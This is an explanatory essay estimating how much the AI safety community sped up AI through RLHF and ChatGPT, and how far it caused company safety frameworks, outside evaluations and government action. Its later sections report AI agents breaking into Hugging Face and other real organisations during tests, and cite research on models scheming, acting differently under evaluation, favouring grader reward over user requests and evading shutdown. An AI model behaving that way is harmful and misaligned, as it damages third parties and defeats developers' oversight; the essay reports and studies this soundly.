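Most people who accuse the safety community of speeding up AI don't say by how much. The few published figures range from a few days to about five years, and nearly all of them are guesses from online discussions in 2023. The most carefully argued estimates concern safety researchers' work on RLHF and its use in ChatGPT.

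### RLHF and ChatGPT

A language model fresh from its initial training continues whatever text it gets, whether or not the continuation is useful. RLHF makes it into an assistant in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each new request, people rank them, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer.
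3. The first model practises on more requests, and training pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

A company can stop after the first step and still have an assistant, so the dispute over RLHF is about how much the other two steps add.

Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He wanted the simplest form of learning from human judgement to work in practice, so that researchers could see where it failed and move on to harder problems. By his account, his team improved the results until they seemed ready for products, and some members then started deploying them.

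In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published a defence of this work. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income because imitation worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it once it mattered more. His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, one of the two LessWrong writers who later claimed that their circle had a large effect on AI timelines. (A note that Christiano added to the post refers to "Oliver's comments".)

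Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. He doubted that others would soon have done the same, because the only other lab with its own RLHF system and a focus on capabilities was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was actually two and a half years, so rivals had even longer to act and didn't. Christiano pointed out, however, that OpenAI had also made the underlying model much more capable in that time.

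### Comparing two models

In 2022, OpenAI offered developers two models that come close to isolating the effect of RLHF. According to the company's documentation, it trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and the model's own answers that reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model as well. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

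He concluded that ChatGPT would have attracted much the same attention if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought it became popular because OpenAI had built it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

Comparing 002 with 003 is an imperfect way to measure the effect of RLHF. OpenAI warned that it might have trained different models on different data, so part of 003's advantage may not come from RLHF. The comparison could also understate RLHF's effect, because 002 had already learned from human ratings, which some people count as RLHF. One participant had found 002 dull in conversation and thought ChatGPT far better on the day it came out. But 003 had appeared only days before ChatGPT, so that improvement includes everything OpenAI had changed since 002.

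Habryka also thought that average quality was the wrong thing to compare, because a company can't put a chatbot in front of millions of people if it sometimes says something disgraceful. He believed that RLHF was much better than imitation at preventing this. Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and users soon got hostile and erratic answers from it. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Another participant answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The Bing chatbot repeated itself a lot, whereas 002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF.

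Neither man had evidence about how many users and investors ChatGPT would have attracted if it had been trained with imitation alone, which is what they disagreed on. The Bing episode makes it plausible that RLHF helped OpenAI release a chatbot without embarrassment, but it is much weaker evidence that RLHF accounts for most of ChatGPT's success.

### The two estimates

Christiano first thought it was unreasonable to say that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment, partly because he and Habryka had different investment totals in mind. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, including what companies like Google spent on their own projects. He also guessed that this total could vary by half from year to year, and that successful products caused about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount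 to add $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano objected that if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. He then replied on Habryka's behalf that independent effects partly cancel out, because some raise investment and others lower it, so their variances add up rather than their sizes. A hundred independent events that each move investment by $10 billion will typically move the total by $100 billion (√100 × 10), not $1,000 billion, so an effect of $10 billion could be quite ordinary.

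$10 billion was a 2–5% increase on the total they agreed on. Christiano guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He estimated the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and guessed that each dollar would speed up progress three to five times as much as an average one. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and estimated a total speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He said he had "huge uncertainty" about how much more some dollars matter than others.

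Christiano later guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. He placed himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not the top ten.

### How money becomes time

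Neither man wrote down a formula, but a simple one reproduces most of their numbers. Suppose AI progress depends on effective inputs, meaning the computation and research that money buys, and that these grow by a factor of g every year. If some event raises them permanently by a fraction x, the world always has the inputs that it would otherwise have had slightly later. The gain in years is the time that ordinary growth would have needed to produce the same increase:

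g^(gain) = 1 + x, so gain = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

| Increase in effective inputs | Gain if inputs double every year (g = 2) | Gain if inputs grow fivefold every year (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| 5% | 3.7 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 6% | 4.4 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 25% | 16.8 weeks | 7.2 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks falls within the range of the first two rows. The last two rows apply Habryka's multiplier, which turns 2% into at least 6% and 5% into at most 25%. If inputs double every year, the result is about 4 to 17 weeks, close to Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks. The two men therefore seem to agree fairly well on how to convert extra money into time, but they disagree about how much relevant money ChatGPT added.

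The formula assumes that the increase is permanent. If progress depends on accumulated inputs, a temporary increase matters less as the total grows. With inputs that double every year, a 5% boost lasting one year gains 1.9 weeks by the end of that year, but 0.9 weeks one year later and less than a day four years later. This supports Christiano's lower figure for a boost of one year.

It also assumes steady growth. If growth slows, the same percentage increase represents more time, because the world would have taken longer to reach that level by itself. A 5% increase represents 3.7 weeks of growth when inputs double every year, but 14 weeks when they grow by 20% a year.

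Another assumption is that 5% more money buys 5% more progress-producing work. This fails if chips or experienced researchers are scarce, because companies then bid up prices and salaries. One participant thought Habryka's total was too high for this reason. If a large technology firm spent $50 billion on AI in a year, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary, it would have to pay about 55,000 people, a large part of its workforce. The participant suggested a total closer to $50 billion for all the major companies.

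That correction increases ChatGPT's estimated effect. An extra $10 billion is 20% of $50 billion, which amounts to almost 14 weeks of acceleration if inputs double every year. Multiplying this result by three to five would correct for the same thing twice, because the smaller total counts only frontier AI and so already leaves out most of the spending that does little to bring AGI closer.

Finally, the formula assumes that the extra money would not have come from anywhere else. Christiano thought ChatGPT drew so much attention because people had underestimated language models, and that they would probably have realized this when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom then, ChatGPT brought it forward by 15 weeks. It brought AGI forward by less than that, because OpenAI and Google were already working on larger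 models and didn't need a boom to continue. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks therefore requires either that GPT-4 would have made less of an impression or that the early start also sped up later progress.

### The guesses and later spending

In early February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Habryka responded by raising his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. Applying that increase to his earlier range of 8 to 16 weeks gives 12 to 24 weeks.

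The $10 billion now looks small. Microsoft's January 2023 deal with OpenAI alone was worth about that much, though the companies were already partners. Generative AI companies raised $25.2 billion that year, so $10 billion would have been about 40% of their funding, but that total excludes what Google and others spent on their own models.

The four biggest spenders on data centres planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026, from about $410 billion in 2025. At that rate, a permanent 2–5% increase in spending equals 1.8 to 4.5 weeks of growth. Chips and methods also improve, so effective inputs grow faster than spending, and the actual time gained is probably shorter.

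If ChatGPT put these four firms' 2025 spending four weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been, it added about $18 billion to their spending that year, and a lead of 16 weeks would mean about $66 billion. So if ChatGPT moved the whole boom forward by even four weeks, it eventually added much more than $10 billion to spending.

We can't tell from later spending which man was closer to the truth, because a boom that started a few weeks later would look almost the same on a graph. But the money they were discussing in early 2023 was tiny compared with what investors spent afterward. How much of that later spending ChatGPT caused depends on how soon something else would have persuaded investors.

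### Estimates for whole companies

Others have guessed at the effects of larger acts, usually with less calculation. In mid-2023, Karnofsky published a plan for reducing AI risk in which a careful frontier company could play a useful part. A commenter replied that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had shortened the time to AGI by three to five months. In the commenter's view, OpenAI had almost no competitors at its level, and it had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. The commenter considered this estimate a minimum, because earlier products attract money, talent and demand for chips, and better AI helps people build the next AI.

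Karnofsky answered that releasing a product months early is very different from bringing AGI forward by the same number of months. OpenAI had already developed the technology behind ChatGPT, and the leading companies had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. He described two extremes. If investment grows with the time since the public became excited, an earlier ChatGPT brings all later investment forward. If investment depends on how good the best available AI is, ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4's stays the same. He expected the truth to lie between the two.

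Karnofsky also didn't see how starting everything three months sooner could make AGI arrive more than three months sooner, since the same investments and product launches would have happened anyway. He is right if the early release only moved the schedule. The commenter's larger figure would require a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and the commenter gave reasons why one might occur but didn't measure it. Karnofsky wasn't neutral, because he had close personal ties to Anthropic's founders, but his distinction between a product and the technology behind it doesn't depend on his neutrality.

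In a 2023 discussion of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought that people with effective altruist or similar motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He noted that most people he talked to had lower estimates. He thought the grant itself had a tiny effect by comparison and was still probably among Open Philanthropy's best, because it bought influence over OpenAI and because most of those people would have worked there without the grant.

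### Estimates for the whole community

Habryka and Pace's claim that their circle had a "quite large" effect on timelines led to another discussion in the spring of 2023. One participant asked whether that meant months or more than a decade, and said a decade seemed too long. The participant argued that without the safety community, serious work on AGI might have started up to ten years later, but video games would still have made chips better and cheaper, and somebody would have tried training much larger models. The participant had done unusual AI experiments for fun and expected that other hobbyists would have noticed the opportunity too. Because the field would have partly caught up, the participant estimated that even starting ten years later would have delayed AGI by less than four years.

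One of the two people who made the claim agreed that a decade on average "seems quite extreme", and put the probability of an acceleration of more than ten years at about 3%. Another participant estimated about five years and was very angry about it. A third had assumed the discussion was about 10 to 40 years, and was not sure that five years of acceleration would outweigh the good done by LessWrong over its whole history, since it had taught many people to think about the danger at all.

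| Author and date | Act judged | Compared with | Time by which AI arrives earlier | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, after January 2023 | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | OpenAI without him | A few days | Guess at a percentage of progress |
| Christiano, 2023 | An extra 2–5% of AI investment | The same world without the money | 1–2 weeks, or under 1 if for one year only | Guess based on growth in investment |
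| Christiano, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | OpenAI doesn't release it | 1–4 weeks | Overall judgement |
| Habryka, 2023 | ChatGPT, mostly credited to RLHF | No ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Extra investment, weighted by its use |
| Commenter on Karnofsky's plan, 2023 | Anthropic's existence for nine months | No Anthropic | 3–5 months | Judgement from release dates |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Effective altruists and similar people at OpenAI | OpenAI without them | 6 months to 3 years | Overall judgement |
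| Participant in the LessWrong discussion, 2023 | A head start of up to ten years | A later start with cheaper computation | Under 4 years | Argument from hardware |
| Another participant, 2023 | The community as a whole | No such community | About 5 years | None given |
| One of the claim's authors, 2023 | The community as a whole | No such community | 3% chance of more than 10 years | Overall judgement |

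The table omits Rethink Priorities' estimate that somebody else would have found GPT-3 or its scaling laws about six months later, because that estimate covers everyone at OpenAI, whatever their motives, and is about the date of a discovery rather than the arrival of AGI.

These are very few estimates for such a common accusation, and no one appears to have surveyed a broad group of experts for theirs. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked when human-level AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was, but not how much the safety community had changed the arrival date. When asked about the community's mistakes, five of the 17 said that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. The subject did not come up in every interview, so the other 12 didn't necessarily disagree. One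 interviewee thought that OpenAI's existence might be good overall because its products had got people interested in AI policy.

Several other critics also give no number. The 2025 essay that calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" says only that they shortened timelines greatly. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world where Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and where no prominent scientist worried about AI. In that world, the public discovers language models in the spring of 2025, nearly two and a half years after ChatGPT's actual release. The essay offers this as a plausible story and warns against drawing firm conclusions from fiction. Companies in the story also adopt these models without any public discussion of catastrophic risk, so the delay does not necessarily make people better prepared.

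### Why the figures are so far apart

Five years is about 400 times as long as Christiano's few days, but the two estimates measure the effects of different things. Christiano considered what one researcher changed during four years at a company that already existed, while the participant who said five years imagined removing the entire community, including its part in starting the companies.

We can check the smaller figures against the larger ones by adding up individuals. If each worried employee at OpenAI sped AI up as much as Christiano estimates he did, and their effects added up, it would take about 40 of them to bring AI forward by six months and about 250 to bring it forward by three years. OpenAI had only about 30 people working on AGI safety at one time. So the upper end of Greenblatt's range can be right only if a few people sped AI up far more than Christiano did. Amodei is the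 obvious candidate, because he pushed for GPT-3.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka considered RLHF the most important act, although it is the subject of the longest and most detailed argument about acceleration. Christiano thought the best argument against what safety researchers did at OpenAI was their involvement in training language models, not RLHF. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more for investment than the step from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to ChatGPT itself.

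How broadly we define the safety community also affects who counts as a substitute. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might not have worked on the method if someone had convinced him that it would help to commercialise AI. Schulman is therefore a good substitute if we ask what would have happened without Christiano, but perhaps not if we ask what would have happened without everyone who worried about safety, because that group may include Schulman.

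Without the safety community, the people who might have done its work on AI include most of the pioneers of deep learning. A participant in the LessWrong discussion listed Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and others who would have worked on AI without that forum. It is hard to believe that AI would have made no progress with these people working on it. But the list shows only who had the skill, and Google, where several of them worked, still didn't build GPT-3 first.

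Estimates also differ over how much of an initial speed-up lasts. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from late 2023, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that RLHF had brought billions of dollars into AI through ChatGPT. Christiano replied that speeding up AI was bad, but that bringing forward the publicity around ChatGPT was much less bad than speeding up AI as a whole. If ChatGPT had not impressed the public, he said, GPT-4 or the model after it might have. He guessed that if AI development were slowed by a year, later catch-up would cancel half to two thirds of the delay.

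If early gains shrink in the same way, an initial lead of four weeks falls to about nine to fourteen days by the time AGI arrives. Christiano's own estimate of one to four weeks may not need this correction, because he meant it as an overall figure and may already have allowed for catch-up. The correction is better suited to estimates that start from a product's release date, such as the three to five months for Anthropic.

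Another forum writer argued that whether the acceleration lasts depends on whether language models had to come before AGI. If they always come a fixed number of years before it, building them a year sooner brings AGI a year sooner. If the gap can vary, OpenAI might have brought language models much sooner but hardly changed when AGI arrives. People would then have had more time to study systems like the dangerous ones before the dangerous ones existed. This writer leaned towards a fixed gap, which implies more lasting acceleration than Christiano's guess about catch-up does.

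Under the growth formula, the largest estimates imply a surprisingly large difference in inputs. If effective inputs double every year, an acceleration of five years means the world now has 32 times the inputs it would otherwise have, and three years means eight times. The community's own small share of the money can't explain such a difference, so the people who give these figures have to argue that the companies the community helped to start persuaded others to spend, and that Google and Microsoft would otherwise have overlooked large models for years.

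Which figure is right matters because a longer acceleration does more harm. In another discussion, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Christiano guessed that a year of acceleration reduces humanity's chance of survival by less than 1%. At an upper limit of one percentage point a year, four weeks would lower that chance by less than 0.08 points, 16 weeks by about 0.3 points and five years by up to 5 points. Someone who thinks losing a year of preparation lowers the chance of survival by far more than one point could accept all of Christiano's estimates of time and still think the acceleration did serious harm.

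## How much of AI companies' safety practice is due to the safety community?

Defenders of the safety community weigh its good influence on AI companies against any acceleration it caused. The leading companies now publish safety policies, let outsiders test their models, and employ researchers who study how AI could escape human control. The community asked for all of this, but companies also adopt safeguards because customers want them, lawyers recommend them, or something has gone wrong.

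Historians and political scientists use process tracing to explain single decisions. They list the possible causes, work out what records each would have left, and look for those records. Dates alone can rule out a possible cause that came after the decision, and a record that only one cause would leave is strong evidence for that cause.

| Possible cause | Record we would expect |
|---|---|
| Safety community | A written proposal before the practice existed, and earlier adoption by companies with close ties |
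| Commercial need | Requests from customers, and equally early adoption by companies with weak ties |
| Liability | A lawsuit or legal advice before the decision |
| Staff pressure | Petitions, resignations or lost recruits before the decision |
| Regulators | Adoption by many companies close to an official deadline |
| Accident | A change soon after an incident, aimed at what went wrong |

Causes can also combine. For example, an accident might determine when a company makes a decision, while earlier advocacy shapes what it decides. Staff pressure is especially hard to separate from the community's influence, because the middle definition of the community includes the companies' safety staff. Most of the relevant emails and meetings are private, so we rely on dates and on explanations from people with a stake in them.

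### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards specific AI capabilities require. Under Anthropic's framework, a model that could help people make biological weapons needs stricter protection against misuse and theft.

ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, developed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, when it was part of a research centre that Paul Christiano had founded. Anthropic published the first framework that September and credited ARC Evals with originating the idea. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies had close ties to the safety community. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had weaker ties and published theirs in February 2025, just before a summit in Paris, the deadline that they and other companies had agreed with governments.

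The safety community therefore seems to explain how the frameworks were designed and why the first companies adopted them, while governments explain much of the later spread. Commercial need doesn't explain the first framework well, because promising to hold back unsafe products has an obvious downside for a company, although a reputation for care can attract customers and staff.

Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". DeepMind took eight months. Publishing later also doesn't prove imitation, since safety staff at all three companies knew the same evaluators. Five weeks after Anthropic published, OpenAI announced that it was working on a policy, which could reflect a quick reaction or independent work. The frameworks themselves provide better evidence of copying. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count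 11 other companies with similar frameworks and report that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

Competition for staff may have helped safety practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Messages between recruiters at OpenAI or Google would be better evidence than Amodei's recollection, because his strategy depends on the claim.

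### Outside testing before release

ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023, six months before any company had a safety framework. It checked whether the models could obtain money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. OpenAI also recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for other dangers in GPT-4.

Outside testing comes partly from beyond the safety community, since software companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws. When Meta released its Llama 2 model in July 2023, it reported that more than 350 people, some from outside firms, had tried to get harmful answers from it, including help with crimes and weapons. Meta reported no test of whether the model could copy itself. That month, Meta and six other companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models.

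A company with weak ties to the safety community was using outside testers within four months of GPT-4's release, but the testers were looking for misuse. Commercial need and government pressure would probably have led companies to run such tests anyway. The community seems to deserve most of the credit for tests of whether a model could escape control, because its members were writing about that danger long before any customer or official asked about it.

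### Alignment research and training

Companies had stronger commercial reasons to adopt alignment training than any other safety practice. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, but a model that follows instructions is also easier to sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, to be helpful and harmless, although it had published no frontier safety framework. Companies would surely have trained their models to follow instructions even if nobody had feared a catastrophe.

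The community deserves more credit for research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Bostrom described the danger in 2014, years before anyone could test for it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several joint studies with OpenAI. One tested training meant to prevent scheming, and another showed that models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. A third found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models increasingly favoured what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for.

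Even this research now has commercial value, because customers don't want a model that ignores their requests in order to get a higher score from a grader. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reportedly turned down an offer after OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That price suggests Goodfire's work is useful for more than preventing a catastrophe.

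Filters against biological weapons are easier to credit to the community. They cost money to run, and they block some legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with its framework, and it activated them in May 2025. The written requirement came before the filters, as we would expect if the framework mattered. No lawsuit or attack had forced Anthropic to build them, though fear of liability might eventually have led it to build something similar.

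### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that language. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some stronger future ones, including protection against theft by hostile governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

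Competition explains this change best. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund, it will now adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The change was less abrupt than it looked, because the second version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

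But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so competition doesn't explain why it waited until 2026. By then its models were close to some of the thresholds in the policy, and Anthropic could no longer show that they hadn't crossed them. It also thought that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and that government help was not coming. The pledge had required little of Anthropic while its models were far from the thresholds, but it was about to require much more.

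Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, led the rewriting, so the change was not simply a company overruling the safety community. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and treats the change as a question of whether the company broke its promises. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Anthropic is not known to have paused any model because of the pledge. The community's claim to credit for the framework therefore depends on the safeguards Anthropic built, such as the filters.

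### The pauses after the summer's break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

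The incidents best explain both pauses, which came within weeks of them and covered the kinds of training and testing that had caused concern. Advocacy alone had not produced such a pause. Thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt, but neither company stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

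The safety community may have influenced how the companies understood the incidents. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the break-ins could be evidence of uncontrollable technology or of ordinary negligence. A company that saw only negligence could have fixed its network settings and kept training. Amodei instead treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning about misaligned AI, an interpretation that safety researchers had spent years developing. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the attack and helped establish what the agents had done.

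### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The events before and after these promises help to test what caused them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of its risk reports in some cases |
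| April | Anthropic lets the trust that helps choose its directors request such reviews |
| July | AI company employees sign "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise embedded evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has started work |
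| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |

Much of the promise's content came from earlier advocacy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites earlier arguments that testing only finished models is not enough, including one METR published in January 2025. METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so Anthropic was already moving towards deeper outside review before the summer, though slowly and without giving evaluators the access an employee has.

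The accident explains the timing of Amodei's proposal better. He gave two reasons for it, the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI. Embedded evaluators were also a suitable remedy. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Staff pressure is also documented. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' statement, which he linked to, and published four days after Coxon's resignation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". That means the discussion took place after the attack, but we can't tell from this whether executives, safety staff or lawyers started it.

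In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points to Anthropic's commercial interests, noting that it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead might well want its rivals to slow down. This is a good reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal that companies agree on limits, but it does less to explain inviting in evaluators, who can embarrass the leader as easily as anyone else.

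The White House accord came 17 days after the two promises, so it can't have caused them, but it helps explain why other companies made a weaker promise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the accord, agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### What the two companies delivered

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

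Anthropic's first named evaluator, however, was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to such commercial ties. Without METR and similar groups, companies that wanted outside scrutiny might have relied mainly on firms like Accenture. If so, the safety community did more to make outside reviews expert and independent than to bring them about.

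OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo has a team of six there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The other two groups, METR and Goodfire, have their own assignments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

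ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as acting under political pressure and notes that California sued the company the same week over 80 alleged incidents. The lawsuit can't be why OpenAI started the programme, because Altman had promised evaluators two months earlier and OpenAI was already finalising contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But fear of lawsuits could have affected the terms, since anything an evaluator publishes might later help a plaintiff.

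OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October also complicates the argument that staff pressure shapes safety practice. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. If the two are right, safety staff had enough influence to help bring evaluators in but could not protect their own contact with them.

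The community also gained a voice on OpenAI's board in early September, when Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the board of its commercial arm. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was appointed only days before Altman's promise, and there is no public evidence that he influenced that promise. To show that he has reduced risk, we would need to find a decision that changed because of his advice.

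### From adoption to lower risk

A safety practice reduces risk only if the company follows it, it works, and it prevents harm that other safeguards would have missed. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

Some of the best evidence is for filters. In an experiment that Anthropic published in early 2025, a model without filters answered 86% of requests designed to get around its safety training, while a model with them answered 4.4%. The experiment didn't measure how many real attackers would have succeeded without filters, or whether those attackers could have used another company's model instead.

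Evidence about biological weapons is harder to get. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more capable models are available by the time such trials finish.

Frameworks can discourage companies from being honest about danger. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this as an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic's new risk reports remove some of that incentive, but the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

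Adopting safety practices does not guarantee that risk falls. OpenAI had a safety framework, an alignment team and years of experience with outside evaluators, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face. These practices may have prevented worse incidents, but nobody has estimated how many, if any.

Embedded evaluators are too recent to have much of a record. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may not achieve much if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. The reports would be evidence of lower risk if they identified a dangerous fault that OpenAI's staff had missed and that OpenAI then fixed.

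## How much government action on AI risk is due to the safety community?

A company can drop a voluntary safety practice when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Governments can make such practices compulsory, or test AI models themselves. Since 2023, Britain has set up a public body that tests models, California has passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI, and the European Union has placed legal duties on the makers of the largest models. Members of the safety community worked on all three, alongside unions, children's groups, intelligence officials and company lobbyists. Process tracing is somewhat easier for government action than for decisions inside companies, because governments publish draft laws, votes and lists of supporters.

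### The Bletchley summit and Britain's AI institute

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government published a white paper on AI that briefly described existential risk as high in impact but low in probability. By June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was planning a global summit on AI safety. Public excitement about ChatGPT can't fully explain the change, because that excitement was already high when the white paper came out.

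In April 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI". Punching Up's *The AI White Paper Explained* (2023) reports that Sunak met the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 May to discuss safety. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. ITPro Today reports that Sunak promoted the summit at the White House within days. The safety community organised the statement, but much of its force came from the company chiefs who signed it. These events were too close together to tell whether Sunak was responding to the campaigners or the chiefs.

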